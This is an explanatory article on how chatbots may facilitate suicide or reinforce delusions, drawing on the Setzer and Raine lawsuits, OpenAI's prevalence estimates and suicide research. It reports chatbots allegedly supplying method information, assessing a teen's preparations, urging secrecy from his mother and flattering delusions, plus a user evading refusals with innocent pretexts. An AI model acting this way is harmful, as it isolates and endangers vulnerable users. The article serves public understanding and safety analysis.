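# Chatbot facilitation of suicide and how it differs from the reinforcement of delusions

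## Suicide facilitation, delusion reinforcement and the label "AI psychosis"

Families, clinicians and journalists have accused AI chatbots of worsening some users' mental health crises. The accusations cover two different harms. Suicide facilitation is chatbot output that makes a suicidal act easier or more likely by giving the user information, isolating them or encouraging them. Delusion reinforcement is chatbot output that confirms or elaborates on a false belief the user holds despite evidence against it. News coverage often calls both "AI psychosis", a press label (not a diagnosis) for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use.

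Daniel and Miriam are two invented chatbot users. Daniel has been thinking about suicide for some weeks. He has no strange beliefs. He knows that he is typing to software, and what he tells it about his job and family is true. The chatbot answers his questions about ways to die and agrees that he doesn't need to tell his sister. Miriam is not suicidal, but she has come to believe that a broadcaster hides messages to her in the weather forecast. When she pastes in transcripts, the chatbot finds the pattern she is looking for and congratulates her on noticing it. A chatbot that was better at correcting false beliefs would have done little for Daniel. Miriam never asked for dangerous information, so a chatbot that was better at withholding it would not have helped her.

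Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia. Readers elsewhere can find a helpline through Befrienders Worldwide.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to a formed plan. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds so firmly that evidence does not shift it. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, rates conviction on a scale from 1 to 100% and reserves the word "delusion" for 100%. At 99% some doubt remains, and clinicians call the belief an attenuated delusion. Psychosis is a broader term. By Girgis's definition, a person has a psychotic symptom if they have delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour or disorganised speech. Mania is a different state, though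 it can occur together with psychosis. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* lists its symptoms as grandiose ideas, increased energy and a reduced need for sleep.

Real cases are less clear-cut than Daniel's and Miriam's. A suicidal person may feel sure that nobody would miss them, which is very often false. But a despairing thought that still leaves room for doubt is not a delusion on Girgis's scale, and a chatbot can help someone towards suicide without endorsing that thought.

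### How chatbots learn to refuse, and to agree

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a recipe. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers. In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. These later stages give the model a strong tendency to decline certain requests, but that tendency can fail when a conversation looks unlike the ones in training.

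OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company applied this to mental health. Staff wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. One taxonomy covers suicide and self-harm, and another covers psychosis and mania. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard for a good reply is somewhat unclear. The model is meant to do more than refuse when a user is suicidal. OpenAI also trains it to direct people to crisis helplines, and to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs when a user seems deluded.

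A second layer of protection is a classifier, a separate model that scores messages for a category such as self-harm but does not write replies. When a score passes a threshold set by the developer, the product can block a reply, display a helpline number or move the conversation to a different model. Developers can use classifiers for crisis detection, which means recognising from a user's messages that the user may be at risk of suicide. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who mention suicide for other reasons, such as novelists, nurses and worried parents. Refusal training and classifiers are both safeguards, a term for any training, filter, product feature or procedure meant to prevent harmful output or its effects.

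The same feedback that teaches a model to refuse can also make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user whatever the merits. Raters tend to like replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, argues in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that this is plainly bad for someone developing a delusion, who gets confirmation when they need guiding back to reality. The effect can be large enough for ordinary users to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

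Sycophancy explains Miriam's conversation fairly well and about half of Daniel's. The chatbot's agreement that his sister need not know looks like sycophancy, but it could answer his factual question without flattering him, simply by failing to refuse.

The kind of product also matters. A general assistant such as ChatGPT exists mainly to answer questions and do tasks, while a companion chatbot, such as those from Replika or Character.AI, acts as a friend, partner or fictional character. A companion that drops its role to recite a helpline number is, in a sense, failing at what it was designed to do, so its makers face a harder problem than the makers of an assistant. But users can become attached to general assistants too. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company trains against what it calls emotional reliance,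 meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

### How suicides came under the label

The idea behind "AI psychosis" began as a guess about delusions, which Østergaard published in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), Østergaard argued that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a dissonance that could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot obligingly confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases and gave hypothetical examples, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot.

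Users, relatives and journalists then began writing to Østergaard about very long chat sessions in which an odd idea had become a firm belief. Dolan reports that monthly views of the editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, alongside a burst of news coverage and the complaints about GPT-4o. The press took up the term "AI psychosis" around the same time. In a second editorial that August, Østergaard called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments, because the evidence so far was mostly anecdotal.

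Specialists soon objected to the name. In September 2025 James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *Wired* that "psychosis" was a misnomer and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better. A message to a language scholars' mailing list, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, quotes the remark. MacCabe's proposal would have narrowed the term, but seven weeks later lawyers were using "AI psychosis" in a much wider sense.

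On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Some plaintiffs say that ChatGPT induced delusions in them; others are families who allege that it induced a relative's suicide. The Tech Justice Law Project lists the suits under the heading *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025), while the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced them as "ChatGPT suicide lawsuits". Neither name fits all seven. Four of the cases concern people who died by suicide, according to AM 920 The Answer's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*.

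Public officials used an even broader category. In December 2025 a group of US attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies, including makers of companion chatbots, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) puts the group at 42 members. Under that heading they listed hospitalisations for psychosis and the suicides of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. They define a "delusional" output as one that is false or likely to mislead, so the word describes the chatbot's text rather than the user's state of mind. Accurate information about suicide would not count. Encouragement might count as "sycophantic", which they define broadly enough to include urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. They objected separately to chatbots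 that support suicide or propose secrecy from parents when talking to children, but only two of the sixteen changes they requested mention self-harm.

There is a serious argument for grouping the two harms together. Girgis concedes to the National Academy of Medicine that reinforcing suicidal thoughts is "technically not AI psychosis", but puts it under the same umbrella because in both cases a person types in a thought, the chatbot strengthens it, and the person acts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article on chatbot safety, treats delusion and suicidal crisis as separate outcomes but describes users drifting towards either one over days or weeks of conversation. Girgis's argument seems right when a chatbot tells a suicidal user that their reasons are good. It fits much less well when the chatbot supplies information, which may make the user better able to act without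 making them more convinced.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in treating psychosis, read the news stories and expected a wave of patients, which never came. "Any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis," Torous says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), and he worries that this makes it harder to identify people whose psychosis a chatbot really did bring on. Torous and two co-authors instead classify cases by the chatbot's role. It may be a catalyst, setting off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, which Torous believes is very rare. It may amplify an existing illness, or be the object of the delusion, as when a user decides that the chatbot is conscious. Or it may be a co-author, developing a story with the user that leads to risky action. Co-authorship is the closest of these roles to suicide facilitation, but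 it requires a shared story, which is absent in Daniel's case.

Researchers also use the term inconsistently. Chereches (2026), in *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized*, reviewed the literature across six fields and found six competing framings of AI psychosis and nine synonyms, each with its own assumptions about cause. The core features Chereches identified include delusional content, feedback loops between user and chatbot, and withdrawal from other people, but not suicidal thinking. No version of the concept had an agreed case definition, although courts and legislatures were already using it.

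### How many users show signs of either

OpenAI is in a position to count, and in October 2025 it published estimates for ChatGPT.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (possible signs of an emergency) |

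The Australian Psychological Society converts the small percentages of users to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users at the time.

The two rows use different thresholds, so they don't establish that suicidal crises are twice as common on ChatGPT as psychotic or manic ones. The 0.15% counts only users who were explicit about a plan or an intention, so it presumably leaves out many with vaguer suicidal thoughts, whereas the 0.07% includes users who showed only possible signs of psychosis or mania. By message the ratio is five to one, but there the suicide category is wider and includes hints.

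The rarity of these messages also makes their rate hard to estimate, as OpenAI acknowledges. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million messages contain 100 real cases. A detector that found all 100 but wrongly flagged one in every thousand ordinary messages would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so counting every flag as real would overstate the true rate elevenfold. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it published no error rate with its estimates. It also warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods and its users changed, and they are now more than a year old.

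OpenAI notes that some users appear in more than one category, but does not say how many show signs of both suicidal intent and psychosis. Its estimates also describe only what users write, not how often ChatGPT helped someone towards suicide or confirmed a delusion, or how many of these people were already unwell beforehand. Both gaps make it much harder to separate the harms. Girgis, using press reports and lawsuits, puts the known cases of AI psychosis in the double digits. That is compatible with 560,000 people a week showing possible signs, because the two figures count different things. Chereches could find no proper prevalence estimate of AI psychosis as of February 2026.

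Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse. Worsened delusions were the main finding, and the researchers recorded suicidal ideation as a separate consequence. Østergaard suspects that many more cases went unrecorded, since the search could find only what clinicians had written down. The group also stresses that the records cannot establish that the chatbots caused the harm.

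## What the chatbots said to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Lawsuits cover far fewer people than the Danish notes but quote those people's conversations at length. They give one side's account, since the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and no court has yet tried the facts of any death described here. The companies have mostly disputed the messages' meaning and effects, and less often whether the chatbot sent them.

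### Sewell Setzer and a character on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after turning 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Garcia's lawyers call it the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

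Garcia alleges that her son became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, and that the two exchanged romantic and sexual messages for months. During that time he spent more time alone in his room and left the school basketball team. A therapist who saw him in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. The attachment is well documented because Setzer wrote in his journal at the time that he had fallen in love with the character and could not go a day without it. It is less clear who wrote the sexual messages, since Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies, and the company said in 2024 that Setzer had written the most explicit ones himself.

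Setzer told the character more than once that he was thinking about suicide, and accounts of its replies differ. Garcia's complaint describes an exchange in which the character asked whether he had a plan. Setzer said he was considering something but didn't know whether it would work, and the character replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. Kevin Roose, who wrote about the chats in the *New York Times* in October 2024, quoted another exchange in which the character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. Both exchanges can be genuine, because a model playing a devoted lover may either plead with the user or go along with him, and both replies suit the part. In the exchanges made public, the character did not step out of its role to direct him to help. The app had a pop-up with a crisis line by the time Garcia sued, but not when Setzer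 died.

The last exchange took place on 28 February 2024. Setzer's parents had taken his phone away after trouble at school, and he had found it again. He wrote that he would come home to the character, which replied, "come home to me as soon as possible". He asked what would happen if he came home right then, and it urged him to. He died shortly afterwards.

The character's lines in that exchange do not mention death. A stranger reading only those lines would probably take them for ordinary role-play, and a filter looking for words about self-harm would not have flagged them. Garcia reads them as encouragement because of the earlier talk of suicide. Whether Setzer took "home" literally, as a place where he would join the character, is a separate question, because the reply could have encouraged him either way.

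### The free-speech ruling and the settlement

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, asked the federal court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. It argued that a chatbot's words are speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive, so a court could not award damages over what the chatbot said. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output with video games and other protected media without explaining why words generated by a language model should count as expression. Conway also allowed claims under product-liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather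 than the ideas its characters expressed, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. So Conway made no finding about what the character wrote or whether it contributed to Setzer's death. The line between design and ideas would also have been hard to apply at a trial. Missing age checks are plainly a matter of design, but an invitation to come home is harder to classify. It consists of words, which the character produced because its designers had built it to stay in role.

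In January 2026, before a jury could decide the matter, Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. Families who had brought similar suits in other states did the same. The parties did not publish the terms. Because of the settlement, no appeal court would review Conway's view of chatbot speech in this case, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

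### From homework to confiding

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He was talking to a general assistant, not a fictional character. The *Complaint* (2025) that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed in August quotes his early questions about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He also asked about university admissions and the rules for teenage drivers.

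Late that autumn he asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely and anxious and had no happiness. It explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him there was no shame in the thought and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out.

The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT also gave Adam information about suicide methods. They say it described several in technical detail, explained what made them more likely to be fatal, and later assessed his preparations. It sometimes added crisis resources to these answers. It once resisted at first, then answered after Adam gave a harmless-sounding reason for asking. The Raines say ChatGPT had earlier suggested such reasons itself, while adding that it was there for him if he was asking for personal reasons.

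The complaint describes four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. ChatGPT's replies in these weeks were more mixed than the complaint's heading for them, "From Confidant to Suicide Coach", suggests. On 10 March, when Adam asked whether it would call him suicidal, ChatGPT said yes, and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. After the third attempt, it warned him he could be in serious danger even though he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. When he said he would act that night, it gently suggested that he reach out for help. The Raines object that it then carried on the conversation as before.

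Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts. It thanked him for trusting it. In late March he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT advised him on covering it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see it and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that such a moment can feel like confirmation of one's worst fears, and that he was not invisible to it. A few days later, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain.

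Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intention so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. It offered to help him work out whom he could safely tell if he ever wanted to, but added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us."

According to the Raines, Adam proposed telling another person about his suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT argued against it. Of all the conduct they describe, this is the hardest to explain as a failure to refuse, because Adam had not asked for dangerous information. It also does not seem like simple sycophancy, since a sycophantic reply would have supported his idea.

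On 6 April, according to the complaint, Adam described the suicide he imagined, and ChatGPT discussed how it would look and praised the description as if it were fiction. The next day it treated his death as more or less settled and described the timing he had in mind as symbolic. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it told him that he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write to them. The complaint gives two dates for this exchange, five days before his death and the day before. In their final conversation, on 11 April, ChatGPT assessed a photograph of his preparations, offered to help improve them and told him that his wish to die did not come from weakness. His mother found his body a few hours later.

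The Raines allege that the chatbot engaged in every form of suicide facilitation within about three months. During that time, it was also sending Adam crisis resources.

### The flagged messages

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger. They say a classifier scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but his last photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user between conversations, had recorded that Adam was 16. By March he was using the product for nearly four hours a day. Yet the Raines say no safeguard ever ended a conversation, notified them or made sure he reached a person who could help.

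The Raines present these scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but they wrote the complaint before the lawsuit could oblige OpenAI to hand over internal records. OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the family's lawyers may have run Adam's saved chats through it afterwards. If so, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's live systems did at the time.

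By the Raines' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, a ratio of about six to one. They offer this as evidence that ChatGPT drove the conversation towards suicide. But their count does not separate harmful replies from messages that mention suicide because they give the number of a suicide hotline.

### What the Raines added in October 2025

In their original suit, the Raines blamed a rushed launch. They said OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to release it a day before a Google event. They said the haste left contradictory rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume that users meant well.

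Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) adds a more serious charge, that OpenAI deliberately loosened its safeguards to keep users engaged. They allege three stages:

| When | What the Raines say OpenAI told ChatGPT to do about suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| From 2022 | Refuse outright to discuss them |
| From 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Give users space to feel heard, never change the subject or leave the conversation, and not encourage or enable self-harm |
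| From 12 February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; suicide and self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content |

They connect the last change to Adam's use. He went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

The dates only partly fit that account. The Raines themselves say ChatGPT was discussing methods with Adam by January, so the February change cannot explain how those discussions began. Looser rules could explain the rise afterwards, but a worsening crisis would also have produced it. The May 2024 change came before Adam used ChatGPT regularly, so there is no record of him talking to the stricter version for comparison.

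Another reason to drop outright refusal, unrelated to engagement, is that a chatbot that ends the conversation at the word "suicide" shuts out someone who has just found the nerve to say it. A chatbot could keep discussing the subject while still refusing information about methods, and the instruction not to enable self-harm suggests that this was at least part of the intention. The Raines' stronger point is their allegation that, in practice, ChatGPT kept talking and also gave that information.

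### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called Adam's death devastating and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its defence has five main parts:

- ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts.
- He told ChatGPT that he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, from at least one other AI platform and at least one website.
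- He said that he had repeatedly asked people for help, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored him.
- He broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, forbid getting round its protections, and require users under 18 to have a parent's consent.

OpenAI added that Adam had avoided warnings by giving innocent explanations for his questions. It also said the complaint's excerpts needed more context, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check the number of referrals or read the context of each quoted message.

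The referrals show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the risk. The *Complaint* more or less concedes them, describing in several places how ChatGPT offered crisis resources and suggested seeking help. But they don't answer the charge that ChatGPT gave Adam technical information, because a reply that includes a helpline number can still give the technical details. They are also a weak answer to the charge that it isolated him, because the Raines quote ChatGPT advising him against telling his mother, and a general recommendation to talk to somebody does not cancel that. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might point to a hotline early in a long conversation and break its own rules later.

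Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are barely in dispute. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes it much harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, and it is a reason not to treat the transcripts as a full explanation of his death. But the Raines don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. They plead that its defects were "a substantial factor", which allows for other causes. Crisis detection also exists to protect users who, like Adam, are already at risk.

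If Adam could read the same facts on a website, ChatGPT's general answers may have made less difference. This does not weaken the other allegations, because a website could not have commented on a photograph of his preparations or discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

OpenAI's point that Adam's cries for help were ignored relies on what he told ChatGPT about people who weren't there to give their side. It does suggest that his isolation had causes outside ChatGPT. But it does little to address the Raines' complaint about ChatGPT's own conduct, which is that when one person disappointed Adam, ChatGPT advised him to be more secretive.

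The terms of use are the part of OpenAI's defense least relevant to the allegations, because they concern what Adam had agreed to and the suit is about how the product behaved. The Raines argue that California law covers any reasonably foreseeable use, and a company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users has clearly foreseen them. The age rule is also a problem for OpenAI if ChatGPT's memory held his age, as the family says. OpenAI's argument that Adam gave innocent explanations is stronger. It addresses the claim that ChatGPT knowingly helped him, at least for the answers it gave after he had misled it, but it does not apply to the exchanges in which he stated his intentions plainly.

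### Zane Shamblin and the question of delusion

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had recently finished a master's degree when he died by suicide in July 2025. His parents were among the seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI that November. They allege that ChatGPT supported his withdrawal from his family, and that during a conversation of more than four hours before his death it repeatedly affirmed his decision and gave him a crisis number only near the end. Much of this resembles the Raines' complaint, and Shamblin, like Adam Raine, had started by using ChatGPT for his studies. But Shamblin was an adult, so parental controls and age checks would not have helped him.

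The Raines' account of Adam's conversations describes no delusion. The closest it comes is a statement that Adam came to believe he had a genuine emotional bond with ChatGPT. That belief may have been mistaken, but the Raines do not suggest that he held it against all evidence, and many users without any psychotic symptoms feel something similar.

Garcia alleges that her son lacked the maturity to understand that the character was not real. But Roose reported that Setzer knew he was talking to software, and the app displayed a notice above the chat saying that everything characters say is made up. Even Garcia describes a child's confusion rather than a psychotic illness.

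McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Shamblin suit, reports an allegation that ChatGPT caused his "mental illness and suicide". "Mental illness" could include delusions, but the reported allegation does not specify any.

One document does use the word "delusional" for Adam and Shamblin. In November 2025 lawyers for the seven new plaintiffs asked the California courts to handle their suits together with the Raines'. Their memorandum, attached to the order from the Superior Court of California, describes each case in one sentence. All eight descriptions list "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms, seven list suicidal ideation, and five list death.

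That description should not be treated as a diagnosis, because the lawyers had a reason to present the cases as similar. In their request, they were arguing that the cases had enough in common for one judge to manage. They also no longer represented the Raines, who opposed the request.

### Where the litigation stands

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order brought together 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431 and paused further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. The coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

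*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product-liability law. That question was still open, and there appears to be no trial date yet.

Four of the November 2025 suits, including the Shamblins', also accuse OpenAI of breaking the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. The Shamblins also allege manslaughter. These are civil claims, in which the families cite the criminal law as evidence of negligence. The claims fit suicide facilitation better than the "delusional disorder" label does, because they don't depend on what the user believed. It may be harder to prove that the aid or encouragement was deliberate when software wrote the messages.

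In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT both coaches users to hurt themselves and reinforces delusions, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users go further than those of many competitors.

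## How method information, secrecy and praise of death add to suicide risk

Psychological theories that long predate chatbots try to explain why some people with suicidal thoughts attempt suicide while most do not. These theories suggest that a chatbot could add to the danger in different ways by giving information about methods, discouraging the user from telling anyone about suicidal thoughts, and praising death. They also suggest that a chatbot can do all of this without making the user believe anything false.

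### From suicidal thoughts to an attempt

Suicidal thoughts are more common than attempts, and attempts are far more common than deaths. *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework* (Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 20 to 40 attempts for every death. For every person who attempts suicide, another one and a half to three have suicidal thoughts. Older theories explained suicide by a painful state such as hopelessness or isolation, so they had trouble explaining why most people in that state never attempt it. In 2005 the American psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed one explanation for the wish to die and another for the ability to act on it. Psychologists call theories that explain the two separately "ideation-to-action" theories.

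Van Orden, Witte, Joiner and colleagues (2010) set out Joiner's theory in detail in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*. They argue that the most dangerous wish to die arises when two states occur together and seem permanent. One is thwarted belongingness, the sense of having no caring relationships. The other is perceived burdensomeness, the belief that one is a liability to other people, combined with self-hatred. Even then, most people do not act, because humans naturally fear death and avoid pain. Repeated painful or frightening experiences can wear down that fear, producing what the theory calls acquired capability.

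In *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, Klonsky and May (2015) argue that pain of any kind, usually psychological, produces suicidal thoughts when combined with hopelessness. Those thoughts grow from moderate to strong when the pain exceeds the person's connectedness, meaning their ties to other people, or to a job, a project or anything else that keeps them invested in living. Strong thoughts lead to an attempt only if the person also has the capacity for one. Capacity depends on inborn temperament and on the acquired capability Joiner described. Klonsky and May add practical factors, including knowledge of a means of suicide and access to it. A chatbot can change what a person knows, whom they confide in and how hopeless their future looks to them, though it cannot change their temperament.

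Klonsky and May tested the theory on 910 American adults recruited online, deliberately including many who had thought about or attempted suicide. Pain, hopelessness and the interaction between them accounted for 41% of the variation in current suicidal thoughts, compared with 30% for Joiner's two states.

Joiner's theory also did poorly in a stricter test. Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, followed patients admitted to 13 German hospitals for severe suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Of the 175 with complete records, 43 attempted suicide within a year. The combination of burdensomeness, low belonging and capability did not predict which patients would attempt suicide, although burdensomeness alone did. Patients who scored one standard deviation above average on burdensomeness had about 2.3 times the odds of an attempt.

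The three-step theory has done better in studies so far. Tsai, Lari and colleagues report broadly supportive results from 190 psychiatric inpatients in *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of suicide in a prospective study*. But the systematic review *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* found little research on the theory in adolescents, the age group of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Both theories are therefore more useful for identifying where a chatbot could do harm than for explaining a particular death.

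### Information about methods

The answers to Daniel's questions about ways to die bear on his practical capacity for suicide. Direct evidence that such knowledge matters is weak. Klonsky and May compared 127 people who had attempted suicide with 246 who had only thought about it. Those who had made an attempt scored only slightly higher on knowledge of and access to means. A randomly chosen person from that group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

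Even that small difference is hard to interpret, because suicidal people look for this information. In the same survey, practical capacity rose much more with current suicidal thoughts than temperament did. Bayliss and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of suicide capability and found the work on practical factors promising but too sparse for firm conclusions.

Evidence about physical access is much stronger. In 2013, Jane Pirkis and colleagues pooled studies of sites where the authorities had made one means of suicide harder to reach. Deaths by that means fell by 86% at those sites but rose by 44% at similar sites nearby, so some people went elsewhere. However, far fewer people had been dying at the nearby sites before, and deaths by that means fell by 28% across the cities as a whole.

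An obstacle can save a life because a crisis often passes, and even a short delay when the crisis is at its worst may be enough. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation.

A chatbot supplies words, and studies of restricting physical access to suicide methods do not show that withholding words has the same effect. Research on news coverage is more relevant. In a 2020 *BMJ* meta-analysis of studies of reporting on celebrity suicides, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that when reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30% in the following weeks. The coverage gave readers no new physical access to the method. They may have learned something from it, or it may have brought the method to mind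 and made it seem more acceptable, but the studies cannot separate these explanations.

Finding the same information on websites would take Daniel time and leave him with doubts about it. A chatbot can apply the information to his circumstances and answer his follow-up questions, which plausibly removes some of the hesitation that would have delayed him. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference this makes.

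The information endangers Daniel because it is accurate, whereas Miriam's chatbot harms her by making her surer of something untrue. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describe research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute. Those people were not deluded, but a researcher studying a case like Miriam's should look for the same growth in conviction. In Daniel's case, measuring only his beliefs before and after the conversation might show no change.

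### Secrecy

When someone discloses suicidal thoughts, other people can stay with them, go with them to a doctor or put a means of suicide out of reach. Crisis organisations train members of the public as "gatekeepers", who ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots might also act as gatekeepers. But a chatbot that advises secrecy makes it less likely that family or friends will find out about the suicidal thoughts and help.

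Van Orden and colleagues list social isolation among the six best-supported risk factors for death by suicide, each supported by more than 15 studies. Klonsky and May found that lacking connection was more strongly correlated with suicidal thoughts among the people in most danger, those high in both pain and hopelessness, than among everyone else (0.36 compared with 0.14). But despair also makes people withdraw, so correlations like these cannot show how much company protects people.

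In 2010 Van Orden and colleagues counted only two interventions that had been shown to prevent deaths by suicide, and both consisted largely of staying in touch. In a trial that Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published in 2001, hospital staff sent short, friendly letters for five years to former patients who had declined further treatment. Fewer of them died by suicide than in a group that got no letters, and the difference was clearest in the first two years. In 2008 Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues reported a trial in five countries that gave people who had attempted suicide an information session and regular follow-up contacts. After 18 months, 0.2% of them had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received the usual care. In both trials someone other than the patient initiated the contact, so the trials are better evidence for staying in touch with people than for disclosure.

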